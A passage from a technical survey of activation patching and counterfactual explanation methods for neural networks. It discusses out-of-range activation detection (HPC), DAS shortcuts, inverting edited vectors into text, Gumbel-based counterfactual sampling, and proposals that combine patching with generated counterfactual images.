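1. For each later MLP neuron, record the range of values it takes on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Run the patched computation again, but clamp every neuron to its range, one layer after another.
3. Measure how much of the logit difference in favour of the patched answer disappears, and divide this by the typical size of the logit difference on natural prompts.

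If the patched logit difference is +3, clamping changes it to −1, and the typical size is 4, HPC is 1.

In the ReLU network from Grant and colleagues, clamping would set unit 3 to zero, so the first shifted activation, which relied on that hidden pathway, would lose its entire score. The second would keep its score, which comes from unit 1. But clamping would miss a patch that set unit 1 to 0.25 and unit 2 to 0.5. No natural class A activation has both values, although each is within its unit's range.

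The results on language models have the same strength and weakness. When the planted pathway pushed single units out of their range, HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on every model. HPC was designed to detect such pathways, and clamping the new units is nearly the same as switching them off, so Liu and Chen treat the high scores as a sanity check.

When every unit stayed in its range, HPC scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. In GPT-2, it scored 0.94 on verbs but 0.54 on gender. A variant of HPC first moves each later layer's activation onto a flat surface through similar natural activations, which can reveal unusual combinations. This variant scored 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on verbs in Qwen, but 0.48 on gender in Qwen and 0.57 on gender in GPT-2.

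The preprint reports no replication by another group. Liu and Chen repeated the experiments on the larger models with three random seeds and reached the same conclusions each time, but results for single configurations are less stable. When they reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and HPC's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

### What DAS finds when a shortcut is available

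Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that already contained the planted pathways. For the three kinds of pathway that show up in single units, the table gives the share of DAS's successes in which the pathways supplied more than half of the preference for the answer.

| Model | "He" or "she" | "Is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
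| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

A high success rate for DAS on the gender task would therefore be almost no evidence about the model's own mechanism. The lower shares for verbs suggest that the outcome depends on how easily the optimiser can use the model's natural signal. Liu and Chen say that this signal is strong for verbs, so the shortcut offered less improvement.

They then prevented DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions in which the activations vary most. If those directions contain the real signal, this *restricted DAS* should fail. On the gender task in GPT-2, it still succeeded in 12% to 26% of cases when the planted pathways were visible in single units, and all these successes depended mainly on them.

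Adding a penalty to the training objective helped ordinary DAS. The penalty measures how far the later layers' activations are from natural ones that go with the intended answer, whereas the loss from Grant and colleagues constrains the patched activation itself. On the gender task in GPT-2, the penalty reduced the share of successes that depended mainly on these pathways from at least 98.5% to below 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS could use the model's own mechanism when the shortcut was penalized. For restricted DAS, at least 92% of the remaining successes still depended on the shortcut. Liu and Chen haven't tried the penalty on the larger models.

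### Whether unmodified models contain such shortcuts

Planted pathways show what a search does when a shortcut exists, but natural ones may look different or be rare. Liu and Chen therefore applied HPC to the unmodified models and counted successful interventions with a score above 1. These made up at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models for full patches, average shifts and ordinary DAS, and there were none in Qwen.

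Restricted DAS gave more mixed results. When it excluded only the main direction of variation and the direction found earlier, it succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of these successes scored above 1. This supports Wu and colleagues, who expect genuine signals to spread over many directions. In Qwen, however, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the gender task scored above 1. All 59 came from patches at the last word that pushed normally active neurons out of their usual range.

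Liu and Chen call these candidates because, without a planted pathway, they can't check whether the model ever uses the same pathway naturally. Clamping can also make a patch look more dependent on unusual activity than it is, if later layers respond to the clamping itself.

The low figures for the other interventions are also limited evidence. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway was visible in single units, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed in its range. HPC clamps only MLP neurons at the last position, so it can't detect a shortcut that runs through attention heads or other words.

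## Whether a changed activation corresponds to any input

An edit to an activation can pass every such test and flip the output through the model's own mechanism without showing what change to the input would flip it. If a model reads a woman's biography and turns her down for a job, she may still want to know what the biography would have had to say instead, and it doesn't help her to hear that one activation would have had to be a different vector.

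There may be no biography that produces the edited vector. There are only finitely many texts of a given length, and each produces one activation at a given place in the network, whereas an edit can move the activation to any point in a continuous space. An edited vector will therefore almost never match the activation of a text exactly. At best, some text produces a nearby activation that the model treats in the same way.

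### Claims that are only about the mechanism

One answer is that the changed activation need not correspond to any input, because patching isn't meant to explain what would happen if the input were different. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) classes most patching studies as claiming that some component or path supports a behaviour of the network. Researchers test such a claim by changing the network and measuring the effect. Similarly, a physiologist can show that a nerve controls a muscle by stimulating the nerve with an electrode, even if nothing in ordinary life would stimulate it that way.

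Matched prompts also give the woman part of what she wants, because changing "queen" to "king" is a change to the input that the researcher has already seen change the output. An edit to an activation found by an optimiser or a probe doesn't come with a second prompt.

However, a claim about a component still depends partly on the inputs. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the indirect effect measured by patching includes interactions with other components. For example, if a model's score is a × b, raising a by 1 raises the score by 1 when b is 1 but by 3 when b is 3. Since b depends on the prompt, so does the apparent importance of a. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend treating these interactions as information about the model, because each way of removing them has its own problems.

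### Turning an edited vector back into text

The other answer is that an explanation must end in something a person can read. CausaLM, an early counterfactual method published by Feder, Oved and colleagues in 2021, trains a language model to forget a concept, such as gender, and compares a classifier's predictions with and without that concept. This estimates how much the concept affects the classifier's predictions on average, but it doesn't produce a changed text to read.

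Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, do produce one. (They later published the work as *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*.) Their method has four steps:

1. An encoder turns a short biography into a single vector, the average of its word vectors in the last layer.
2. An edit changes this vector. One of the edits they test is the second map of Singh and colleagues, which gives men's biographies the same average and spread as women's, or the reverse.
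3. A language model trained for the purpose guesses a text from the edited vector.
4. The encoder turns the guess into a vector, and a second language model uses the remaining difference to improve the guess. This step repeats up to 20 times.

If enc is the encoder and f is the edit, the new text is

s′ = enc⁻¹(f(enc(s)))

where enc⁻¹ stands for steps 3 and 4, which only approximate a true inverse.

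The edits mostly had the intended effect. Human raters read 10% of the men's biographies as being about a woman before the edit towards "female", and 86% after it. The edit towards "male" raised the share of women's biographies read as being about a man from 3% to 82%.

But the edit changed more than gender in the texts. When Avitan and colleagues moved doctors' biographies from male to female, "Dr." often became "Ms". In one example, a paediatrician certified by the American Board of Pediatrics became one certified by an academy of nurse practitioners. Edits towards "male" made words such as "developer" and "managers" more common.

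We should expect this from a map that matches whole groups. If men's biographies mention software more often than women's, making the groups' averages equal also removes some of the information about software. So if the edit changes a model's prediction of someone's profession, that may be because it changed the evidence about the profession. A researcher who saw only the vectors could easily attribute the whole effect to gender.

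Avitan and colleagues also tried an edit that erases gender, so that no linear classifier can predict it from the vectors. Raters read 66% of the resulting texts from women's biographies as being about men and 26% as being about women, and could not tell the subject's gender in the other 8%. Biographies normally contain gendered pronouns, so the inverter probably had to use one. A vector without gender may be a good test of what a model uses and still have no natural counterpart among biographies.

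### How much of the change comes from the inverter

Even when the vector hasn't been edited, the inverter paraphrases the text and gets some numbers and places wrong. When Avitan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict professions from reconstructed biographies instead of the originals, its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 81.5%. The reconstructions were also *more* predictable to language models than the originals. This suggests that the inverter replaces unusual details with common ones, so fluent text is weak evidence that it translated the vector accurately.

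To allow for the inverter's errors, they compare word frequencies in reconstructions from edited vectors with those in reconstructions from unedited ones. This removes the errors the inverter makes on ordinary vectors, but not any extra errors it makes on edited vectors, which may be unlike its training vectors. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate changes caused by the edit from those caused by the inverter.

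The method is also harder to apply to patching. It inverts one vector that summarises a whole text, whereas a patch usually changes only one vector in a large grid. A text that matched the patched vector might not match the rest of the grid.

### A comparison with real counterfactual texts

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) provides a useful benchmark for translated edits. It starts from biographies in which a set of rules has swapped the gendered words, so the true counterfactual text is known. One can encode this text and decode it again to see how well the inverter works on a vector that certainly corresponds to an input.

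Saillenfest's own edit uses an invertible map for each group, which turns the group's vectors into a standard bell-shaped cloud. If fᵢ is the map for the original group and fⱼ the map for the target group, the edited vector is

x′ = fⱼ⁻¹(fᵢ(x))

An activation one standard deviation above its own group's average moves to one standard deviation above the target group's average. For bell-shaped groups in one dimension, this matches Singh and colleagues' second map. More generally, MUtE can also adjust for differences in the groups' shapes.

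The table gives results for 628 biographies with fewer than 32 tokens. Saillenfest describes the overlap scores as comparisons with the true counterfactual texts in one place and with the source texts in another, but these texts differ only in gendered words.

| Vector given to the inverter | Overlap of word sequences (BLEU, out of 100) | Overlap of single words (ROUGE-1) | Gendered words that match the target | Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) |
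|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding of the true counterfactual text | 78.7 | 0.92 | 98% | 0.98 |
| Original plus the difference in averages | 61.0 | 0.84 | 46% | 0.97 |
| Original after matching average and spread | 60.5 | 0.85 | 65% | 0.97 |
| Original after MUtE | 32.9 | 0.67 | 85% | 0.93 |
| Original after a linear approximation of MUtE | 31.2 | 0.66 | 92% | 0.93 |

The simple shift left more than half of the gendered words wrong. Saillenfest concludes that the two simpler edits get high overlap scores mainly because they change too little. The diffusion method that preserved digits by not changing them had the same problem. Some texts were half changed. For example, one began "He received her BA in Mathematics Education" after the edit that matches average and spread. The edited vector may have landed between the vectors of ordinary biographies.

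Saillenfest's description of MUtE as preserving the core meaning also seems too generous. The first row shows that a text can have almost all its gendered words changed and still score 78.7 for overlap, so changing gender doesn't by itself explain the drop to 32.9. In the same mathematician's biography, MUtE got the pronouns right but moved his college from Pennsylvania to South Carolina and added a made-up "Eric University". Either the edit changed unrelated information, or it produced a vector that the inverter couldn't decode accurately. Either way, the woman with the rejected biography would get misleading advice.

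### Holding the sampling noise fixed

A further problem arises when a language model generates text, because it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. If we edit the model and run it again, the new text differs from the old partly because of the edit and partly by chance.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which has three levels. The lowest concerns associations, such as whether an activation predicts a refusal. The second concerns interventions, such as how often a model refuses after we change the activation. The third concerns counterfactuals, such as whether a model that complied in a particular run would have refused in that same run if the activation had been different. Answering this last kind of question requires holding everything else about the run fixed,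 including the random choices.

They do this with the *Gumbel-max trick*. For each candidate token, they draw a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell, and add it to the token's logit. They then pick the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigned to it, while keeping the noise separate from the model's computation.

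For example, suppose two tokens have logits (2, 1) and the noise is (0.1, 0.8). The totals are 2.1 and 1.8, so the model outputs token 1. An edit changes the logits to (1, 1.5). With the same noise, the totals are 1.1 and 2.3, so in this run the edit would have changed the output to token 2. With noise of (1.5, 0.2), the totals are 3.5 and 1.2 before the edit and 2.5 and 1.7 after it, so the output would have stayed token 1.

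If we draw new noise, the edited model outputs token 2 in 62% of runs, which is the probability of token 2 under the intervention. But if we use only the noise values that made the original model output token 1, the edited model outputs token 2 in about 48% of runs. This is the probability that a run that gave token 1 would have given token 2 with the edit.

Usually we have the text but not the noise. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues therefore draw noise that is consistent with the text. For each token in the text, they

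1. draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution centred on the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits (about 2.31 for the logits 2 and 1);
2. draw a total for every other token, subject to its being lower than the winning one;
3. subtract the logits from the totals to get the noise.

If the winning total is 2.1 and the other is 1.8, this recovers the noise in the example. The edited model is then run with the recovered noise. The unedited model would reproduce the original text exactly with the same noise, so any difference is due to the edit.

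The result still depends on the assumed sampling method. Consider a sampler that draws a number between 0 and 1, lists the tokens from most to least likely, and gives each a share of the interval equal to its probability. Before the edit, token 1 gets the numbers up to 0.73. After the edit, token 2 comes first and gets those up to 0.62. So about 85% of the runs that gave token 1 would have given token 2, rather than 48%, although both samplers give every token the same probability in ordinary use. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues acknowledge that other choices are possible and defend theirs mainly because it is simple and has long been used in research on human choices. A developer who has kept the random seed and knows the sampler can avoid the problem by replaying the actual noise.

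### Side effects of common edits

They used the method to test whether edits change only what they are meant to. They prompted GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B with the first five words of Wikipedia sentences, generated 500 continuations for each edit, and worked out what each continuation would have been in the edited model. The edits included steering, instruction tuning, and MEMIT, which changes some of a model's weights to alter a fact. Few of the sentences were related to the edits, so a precise edit should leave nearly all of them unchanged.

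MEMIT was the most precise of the edits, changing the text least. After it edited the model to place the Louvre in Rome or koalas in New Zealand, the counterfactual sentences differed from the originals by 10–15% in normalised edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. These distances exaggerate the direct side effects, because one changed word alters the context for all the words after it.

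Another test used 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. Only 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome, and the rest still placed it in Paris. Other details changed too. In one counterfactual, the Louvre's founding moved from Paris in 1308 to Rome in 1108, and its founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to a pope. This change isn't minimal, but it is hard to call it simply a fault, since a model that places the Louvre in Rome might reasonably change its founder as well.

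### What patching can support

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) applies Pearl's hierarchy to interpretability research and places activation patching on the second level, intervention. Patching can support the claim that changing a component changes the output on the tested prompts, but not that this component is *the* mechanism, because other components might have the same effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists assumptions that patching studies rarely state, such as that the patched components account for all the causal pathways.

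Joshi, Mueller and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. The wording of about half the claims could suggest a higher level of the hierarchy than the method reached. Language models did most of the classification, so this figure is only a rough estimate.

They also argue that patching doesn't establish counterfactuals about single runs. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have said if its layer-5 activation had come from a prompt about the Colosseum. Pearl's procedure infers the hidden background factors behind the original run, changes the activation, and then computes the result with those factors held fixed. They think patching performs only the second of these steps, because it has no structural model for the other two.

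When the measured output is a logit difference, a patched run is both an intervention and a counterfactual. The prompt and weights fix the logits, so there are no hidden factors to infer. The network's own layers provide the structural model, and we know every equation in it. Running the later layers with the Colosseum activation therefore gives exactly the logits that this run would have had with that activation. The same is true of the output text if the model always picks the most likely token, but not if the text is sampled, because sampling adds noise after the logits are computed.

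Joshi, Mueller and colleagues ask, as an open question, when patching coincides with a counterfactual, and this is at least one such case. This case also weakens their claim that patching can't show that a component was necessary. They define a component as necessary for an output if setting it to zero would have changed that output on the same input. If the output is deterministic, one can test this by running the network with the component set to zero, although a different replacement value might give a different answer. An average over many prompts is less informative, since an average effect of 0.5 could mean that every logit difference changed by 0.5, or that half of them changed by 1 and the rest didn't change.

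Their caution is still justified for claims about anything beyond the network's own variables. The patched run shows what the logits would have been with another vector at layer 5, but not that the vector stands for a location. It also doesn't settle the woman's question of whether the model would have accepted her if she had been a man. The answer depends on hidden factors in how her biography came to be written, including whether a man would have had the same career and described it in the same words. If we swap the gendered words, we assume that he would. If we instead match men's and women's biographies as groups, we change whatever differs between them on average. Measuring the network's activations can't show which of these she means.

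## Methods that combine the two, and what each could take from the other

Some recent systems edit a model's own features, decode the result into an image, and run the model again on that image. They change the model's internal representation directly and still give people an image to look at.

### Reflecting an embedding across the boundary

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, edit the features of *foundation models*, which are large general-purpose models that other people build classifiers on. For photographs of faces they use CLIP, which turns an image into a single vector z, its embedding. Their disentangled diffusion autoencoder (DiDAE) leaves CLIP unchanged and works as follows:

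1. It records z, along with a noise code for details that z leaves out, such as background and texture.
2. It splits z into components along a fixed set of directions. These come from labelled attributes, or from the directions in which embeddings vary most.
3. It moves z along one direction v until the classifier's score has the same size but the opposite sign.
4. A diffusion model decodes the new embedding, using the original noise code.

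If the classifier's score is w · z, with a boundary at zero, step 3 has an exact solution:

z′ = z − 2 · (w · z) / (w · v) · v

For example, if w is (1, 2) and z is (2, 1), the score is 4. For the direction v = (0, 1), w · v is 2, so the edit subtracts 4 from the second coordinate. This gives z′ = (2, −3) and a score of 2 − 6 = −4. The table compares this edit with two others that reach the same score.

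| Direction of the edit | New embedding | Length of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Second component only | (2, −3) | 4 |
| First component only | (−6, 1) | 8 |
| Straight across the boundary | (0.4, −2.2) | 3.6 |

The shortest edit changes both components, which in a photograph might mean changing hair colour and gender together. DiDAE makes a longer edit so that it can change one component at a time, and it needs no optimiser. But the formula doesn't limit the edit's length. If w · v were 0.1, the embedding would have to move 80 units, probably far from the embedding of any real image. Bender and Morik suspect that some of their reflected embeddings end up where the decoder works badly.

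When the classifier is a linear layer on top of CLIP, z and w both belong to the model being explained. For any other classifier, DiDAE first trains a linear layer on CLIP's embeddings to imitate it, so the edit takes place in CLIP's representation space rather than the classifier's.

To filter out adversarial examples, Bender and Morik count a flip only if a second classifier, trained from scratch to imitate the first, also gives the new label. For a hair-colour classifier built on CLIP, 49% of DiDAE's counterfactuals passed, compared with 10.5% to 11.5% for three older diffusion methods. For a separate image classifier, 42% passed, compared with 92% for SCE, a gradient-based method. DiDAE made about 12 counterfactuals a second, while SCE took about 50 seconds for each.

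### Checking the edit on the real classifier

A later version, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), replaces the reflection with a limit taken from data. The method moves a component to the lowest or highest value it has on a set of validation images. In the example above, the second coordinate must fall below −1 to cross the boundary. If its lowest observed value is −1.5, the edit stops at (2, −1.5) with a score of −1. If the lowest value is −0.5, the score only falls to 1 and the edit fails. The new coordinate comes from a real image, but the whole vector may still be unnatural, as with the swapped coordinates in activation patching.

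This version can also rank directions by how much a classifier relies on them. An edit counts only if it passes three tests:

- the linear imitation changes its answer on the edited embedding;
- the real classifier changes its answer on the decoded image;
- encoding that image again shows that the component moved in the requested direction.

Bender and colleagues tried this on a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats that they had trained to rely on water jets. For the water-jet direction, 444 edits passed the first test, 109 also passed the second, and 92 passed all three. Another direction, which an automatic tool had labelled "hertfordshire", ranked second on the first test, with 309 passing edits, but only 4 passed all three. A ranking based only on edited embeddings would have badly overrated this direction. The drop could come from the imitation, which uses CLIP's features while the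 real classifier uses another model's, or from the decoder.

In a classifier of freight and passenger cars trained on ordinary photographs, the method found a previously unreported reliance on rail tracks. However, many of the edits redrew the whole scene instead of adding rails, and often no car remained. The third test only confirms that the "tracks" component moved, so something else in the new scene could have caused the flip.

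### Editing concepts in cancer tissue

*SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop on microscope slides, which are too large to generate in one piece. The classifier cuts a slide into tiles, and a fixed encoder turns each tile into a vector of 1,536 numbers. The classifier then takes a weighted average of these vectors. A sparse autoencoder turns each tile's vector into a code of 12,288 features.

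To change a prediction from normal to tumour, Qin and colleagues pick the feature whose weighted average is highest in tumour slides relative to normal ones. They find the ten training tiles where this feature is strongest and average the complete codes of those tiles to get a prototype p. Each tile they edit then changes from its original code c to

c′ = (1 − s)c + sp

where s is usually 0.9. They decode c′ into a tile vector, mix one part of it with nine parts of the original vector, and give the result to a diffusion model, which draws the new tissue. The encoder and classifier then process this tissue like any other. Changing only the single feature often produced unrelated changes or visible flaws, so they use the whole prototype.

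They tested nine changes of diagnosis on 134 slides, editing the tiles with the most weight first. For colon tissue, the probability of a tumour approached 1 after they edited about 6% of the tiles. Changing head-and-neck tumours from negative to positive for human papillomavirus was much harder. The probability passed 0.5 only after they edited half of the tiles, and reached about 0.7 when they edited all of them.

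Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, two for each case. In 55 of 60 judgements (91.7%), they found SCALE's images more plausible than those from two simpler versions of the method. In 58 (96.7%), they thought the edited image fitted the requested class better than the original did. Both are fairly easy tests, because one of the simpler versions left visible seams and the original image came from the other class. Neither shows whether the edited tissue could pass for real tissue of the requested class.

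The classifier's response is more informative because Qin and colleagues chose the feature for its association with the diagnosis, not by optimising the output, so the predictions could easily have stayed the same. However, the diffusion model may have changed more than the chosen concept.

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on time series without access to the activations of the model it explains, so the autoencoder acts as an added generator rather than a description of that model's own features. The paper proves that the autoencoder ranks concepts correctly by their effect on the output if the errors in its counterfactuals are small enough. For example, if two concepts have true effects of 0.5 and 0.3, errors below 0.1 can't reverse their order. It is hard to know whether the errors are small enough, because measuring them requires the true counterfactuals,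 which nobody observes.

### Predicting what a patch would do

The systems above turn an edit into a picture. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead train language models to describe the result of a patch in words. They use pairs such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", and divide the network's layers into four blocks. For one block and one word at a time, they average the activations from the Rome run over the block's layers and copy this average into each of those layers in the Paris run. The explainer model receives the sentence, the patched block and word, and the copied vector. It must predict whether the answer changes and, if so, to what.

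After training, Qwen3-8B, an open language model, exactly predicted the results of patches to its own activations in 64.0% of cases. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, did so in 54.1% of cases after training on the same patches, and Qwen3-8B without this training did so in 5.0%. Li and colleagues take the gap between the two trained models as evidence that a model has some privileged access to its own workings. An explainer that is wrong about a third of the time can suggest which patches to run, but can't replace running them. Li and colleagues also say that people must check such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

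### What patching could take from counterfactual explanation

Patching could take over the search for a small change. A patch that flips the answer often copies a vector of thousands of numbers, many of which may not have been needed. If h_t and h_s are the activations in the target and source runs, one could set

h′ = h_t + m ∘ (h_s − h_t)

where each entry of the mask m lies between 0 and 1, and look for the mask with the smallest sum that still gives the foil.

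For example, suppose the later layers compute the score h₁ + 3h₂ − 4 and give the foil when it is positive. The target activation (0, 1, 2) scores −1, and the source activation (0.5, 2, −1) scores 2.5. Copying only h₁ from source to target raises the score to −0.5, copying only h₃ changes nothing, and copying only h₂ raises it to 2, which gives the foil. The search would also find that h₂ needs to move only slightly more than a third of the way from 1 to 2.

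Researchers have tried parts of this. Goyal and colleagues search for a mask of 0s and 1s in bird photographs. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) varies the strength of patches in vision-language models, moving whole vectors 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the way to the source. Combining the two to explain single decisions by language models seems to be only a proposal.

A search of this kind optimises the output, so it can find shortcuts. The mask gives some protection. In the two-unit example from Makelov and colleagues, the dormant unit is 0 in both runs, so no mask over the units can activate it. This protection disappears if the search can rotate the activation first, as DAS does. Partial copying also creates values that neither run contained. For example, copying halfway between two opposite weekdays on the ring would put the activation in the empty centre. Researchers should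 therefore report the effect of the full copy as well.

Counterfactual methods could also supply source runs with features that the original input lacks, which researchers who write pairs by hand may not think of. A search for pertinent negatives could find what to add, and the resulting input could serve as the source. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tests this kind of addition in a vision model that counts objects. Copying in the activation of an additional object changed the count from one to two, but only in early layers. Automating the choice of what to add is still a proposal.

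Changing a concept in the input changes every copy of it that the model stores, whereas patching one direction may miss some copies. Bender and colleagues report a result consistent with this from comparing two ways to stop a CLIP-based hair-colour classifier from relying on gender. Removing the gender direction from the embeddings and retraining closed 23% of the gap to perfect accuracy, averaged over groups, while retraining on counterfactual images closed 71%.

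Finally, patching studies could routinely report the size and plausibility of their edits, as many counterfactual studies do. They could measure size as the length of the change relative to the usual distance between two natural activations, and plausibility as the distance from the patched activation to natural ones, which Grant and colleagues already recommend reporting. These numbers would help readers compare patches, but Liu and Chen's results suggest that they wouldn't show which mechanism a patch used.

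### What counterfactual explanation could take from patching

A counterfactual image shows what to change in the input, but not where in the network the change matters. Patching could help find where. In the study of object counting, copying one object's middle-layer activation from a one-object image into a run with two objects changed the answer from two to one, although the image still contained both objects. By that depth, the activation at a single object apparently carried information about the total, which the images alone could not have revealed. Vandenhende and colleagues note that a classifier can be split at any layer, so one could repeat their search for regions at several depths and compare the results.

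Counterfactual methods could also take more of their new values from real inputs. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) does this without a generator. For an image that the classifier labels healthy, the method finds the most similar image labeled diseased and the pixels that explain the diseased label. It uses those pixel values to alter the healthy image, starting with a small change and making larger ones if the label stays the same. SCALE's prototypes and DiDAE's observed ranges are compromises, since the values come from real images but a generator produces the result. Real values can still combine into an unrealistic image, as the bird with two heads showed.

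Latent counterfactual methods would benefit most from borrowing a check that the prediction flipped because of the intended edit, not an accidental change made by the generator. Simple controls would test whether the prediction also changes after decoding the unedited code, or after an edit of the same length in a random direction.

Patching allows a stricter test when the concept has a known direction in the explained model. A researcher can run the model on the counterfactual image and copy only the activation's component along that direction into the run on the original image. If the label flips, the change in that component was enough by itself. If the label flips only when the researcher also copies the rest of the activation, either the generator's other changes contributed or the model stores the concept in more than one place.

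### A procedure that links the two

The most direct way to combine the methods is to use a counterfactual and its original as the pair of inputs for patching:

1. Generate the counterfactual, and also decode the original's unedited code to get a reconstruction. Check that the model gives the foil for the counterfactual and the fact for the reconstruction.
2. Use these two as the source and target inputs. Both have passed through the generator, so errors that they share won't appear as differences.
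3. Patch one layer and one position at a time, in both directions.
4. Where a patch into the reconstruction's run gives the foil, shrink it with a mask.
5. Apply the clamping test to the later layers, using ranges recorded on real inputs, and check that the patch still gives the foil.

xGEMs left open whether the hair-colour classifier relied on gender or the generator just changed gender along with hair colour. Activation patching could help settle this. In an early layer, one could copy the counterfactual's activations into the original's run, first only those over the hair, then only those over the rest of the face. If the hair alone flips the label, the classifier doesn't need the change in gender. The test becomes unreliable in later layers, because each position also contains information from others.

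The closest counterfactual is often a poor source for a partial activation patch. It only just produces the foil, so copying part of its activation is often not enough to do the same. A partial patch is more likely to succeed if the counterfactual is well past the boundary, like DiDAE's reflection from 4 to −4.

The closest published example seems to be *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* by Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026). They study racial bias in a transformer that makes predictions from tables, using records of children with suspected urinary infections and of criminal defendants. They change the race in each record and use a language model to predict and adjust any other entries that would differ as a result. They then patch activations between the original and changed records to separate the effect of race that passes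 through a layer from the effect that bypasses it.

This differs from the procedure above because they choose the change to the input instead of searching for one that gives a foil. They also don't shrink the patches or test later layers for unnatural activity. To choose a layer, they set each layer's contribution to zero, but even the most important layer accounted for only 1.6% of the effect of race, so they hardly localised the effect. Anderson and colleagues describe earlier work by Singla and colleagues on image classifiers, which tests whether the effect of a counterfactual change passes through hidden units associated with clinical concepts. The full procedure is still a proposal, unless someone has combined all five steps elsewhere.

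Its main weakness is that it inherits the generator's errors. If the generator can't draw a texture, the texture never enters the pair, so patching can't find what processes it. Anderson and colleagues give some evidence that the quality of counterfactuals matters. They steered the model away from using race with a vector, the difference between its activations on the original and changed records. On the infection records, the vector from records in which only race had changed reduced the average effect of race on predicted probabilities by 0.154, but also lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. The vector from the language model's records reduced the effect by only 0.021 and left accuracy unchanged. They suspect that changing race alone creates unrealistic records, and that the first vector partly reflects this. However, the two sets of records also differed in size and filtering.

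The positions in the two inputs may also not correspond, for example if a counterfactual moves an object or adds a word. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* avoids this by using prompts that differ in one item and checking for each model whether the pair is suitable for patching a single token. Matching regions with an auxiliary network, as Vandenhende and colleagues do, would add another outside model.

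The procedure also takes a lot of compute. For a model with 32 layers and an input of 20 tokens, step 3 alone takes 32 × 20 × 2 = 1,280 patched runs for one pair, and testing four strengths raises this to 5,120. Another counterfactual for the same decision may involve different components, so one would need to repeat the experiment for several counterfactuals. A model trained to predict patching outcomes could reduce the compute needed by suggesting which patches to run first.
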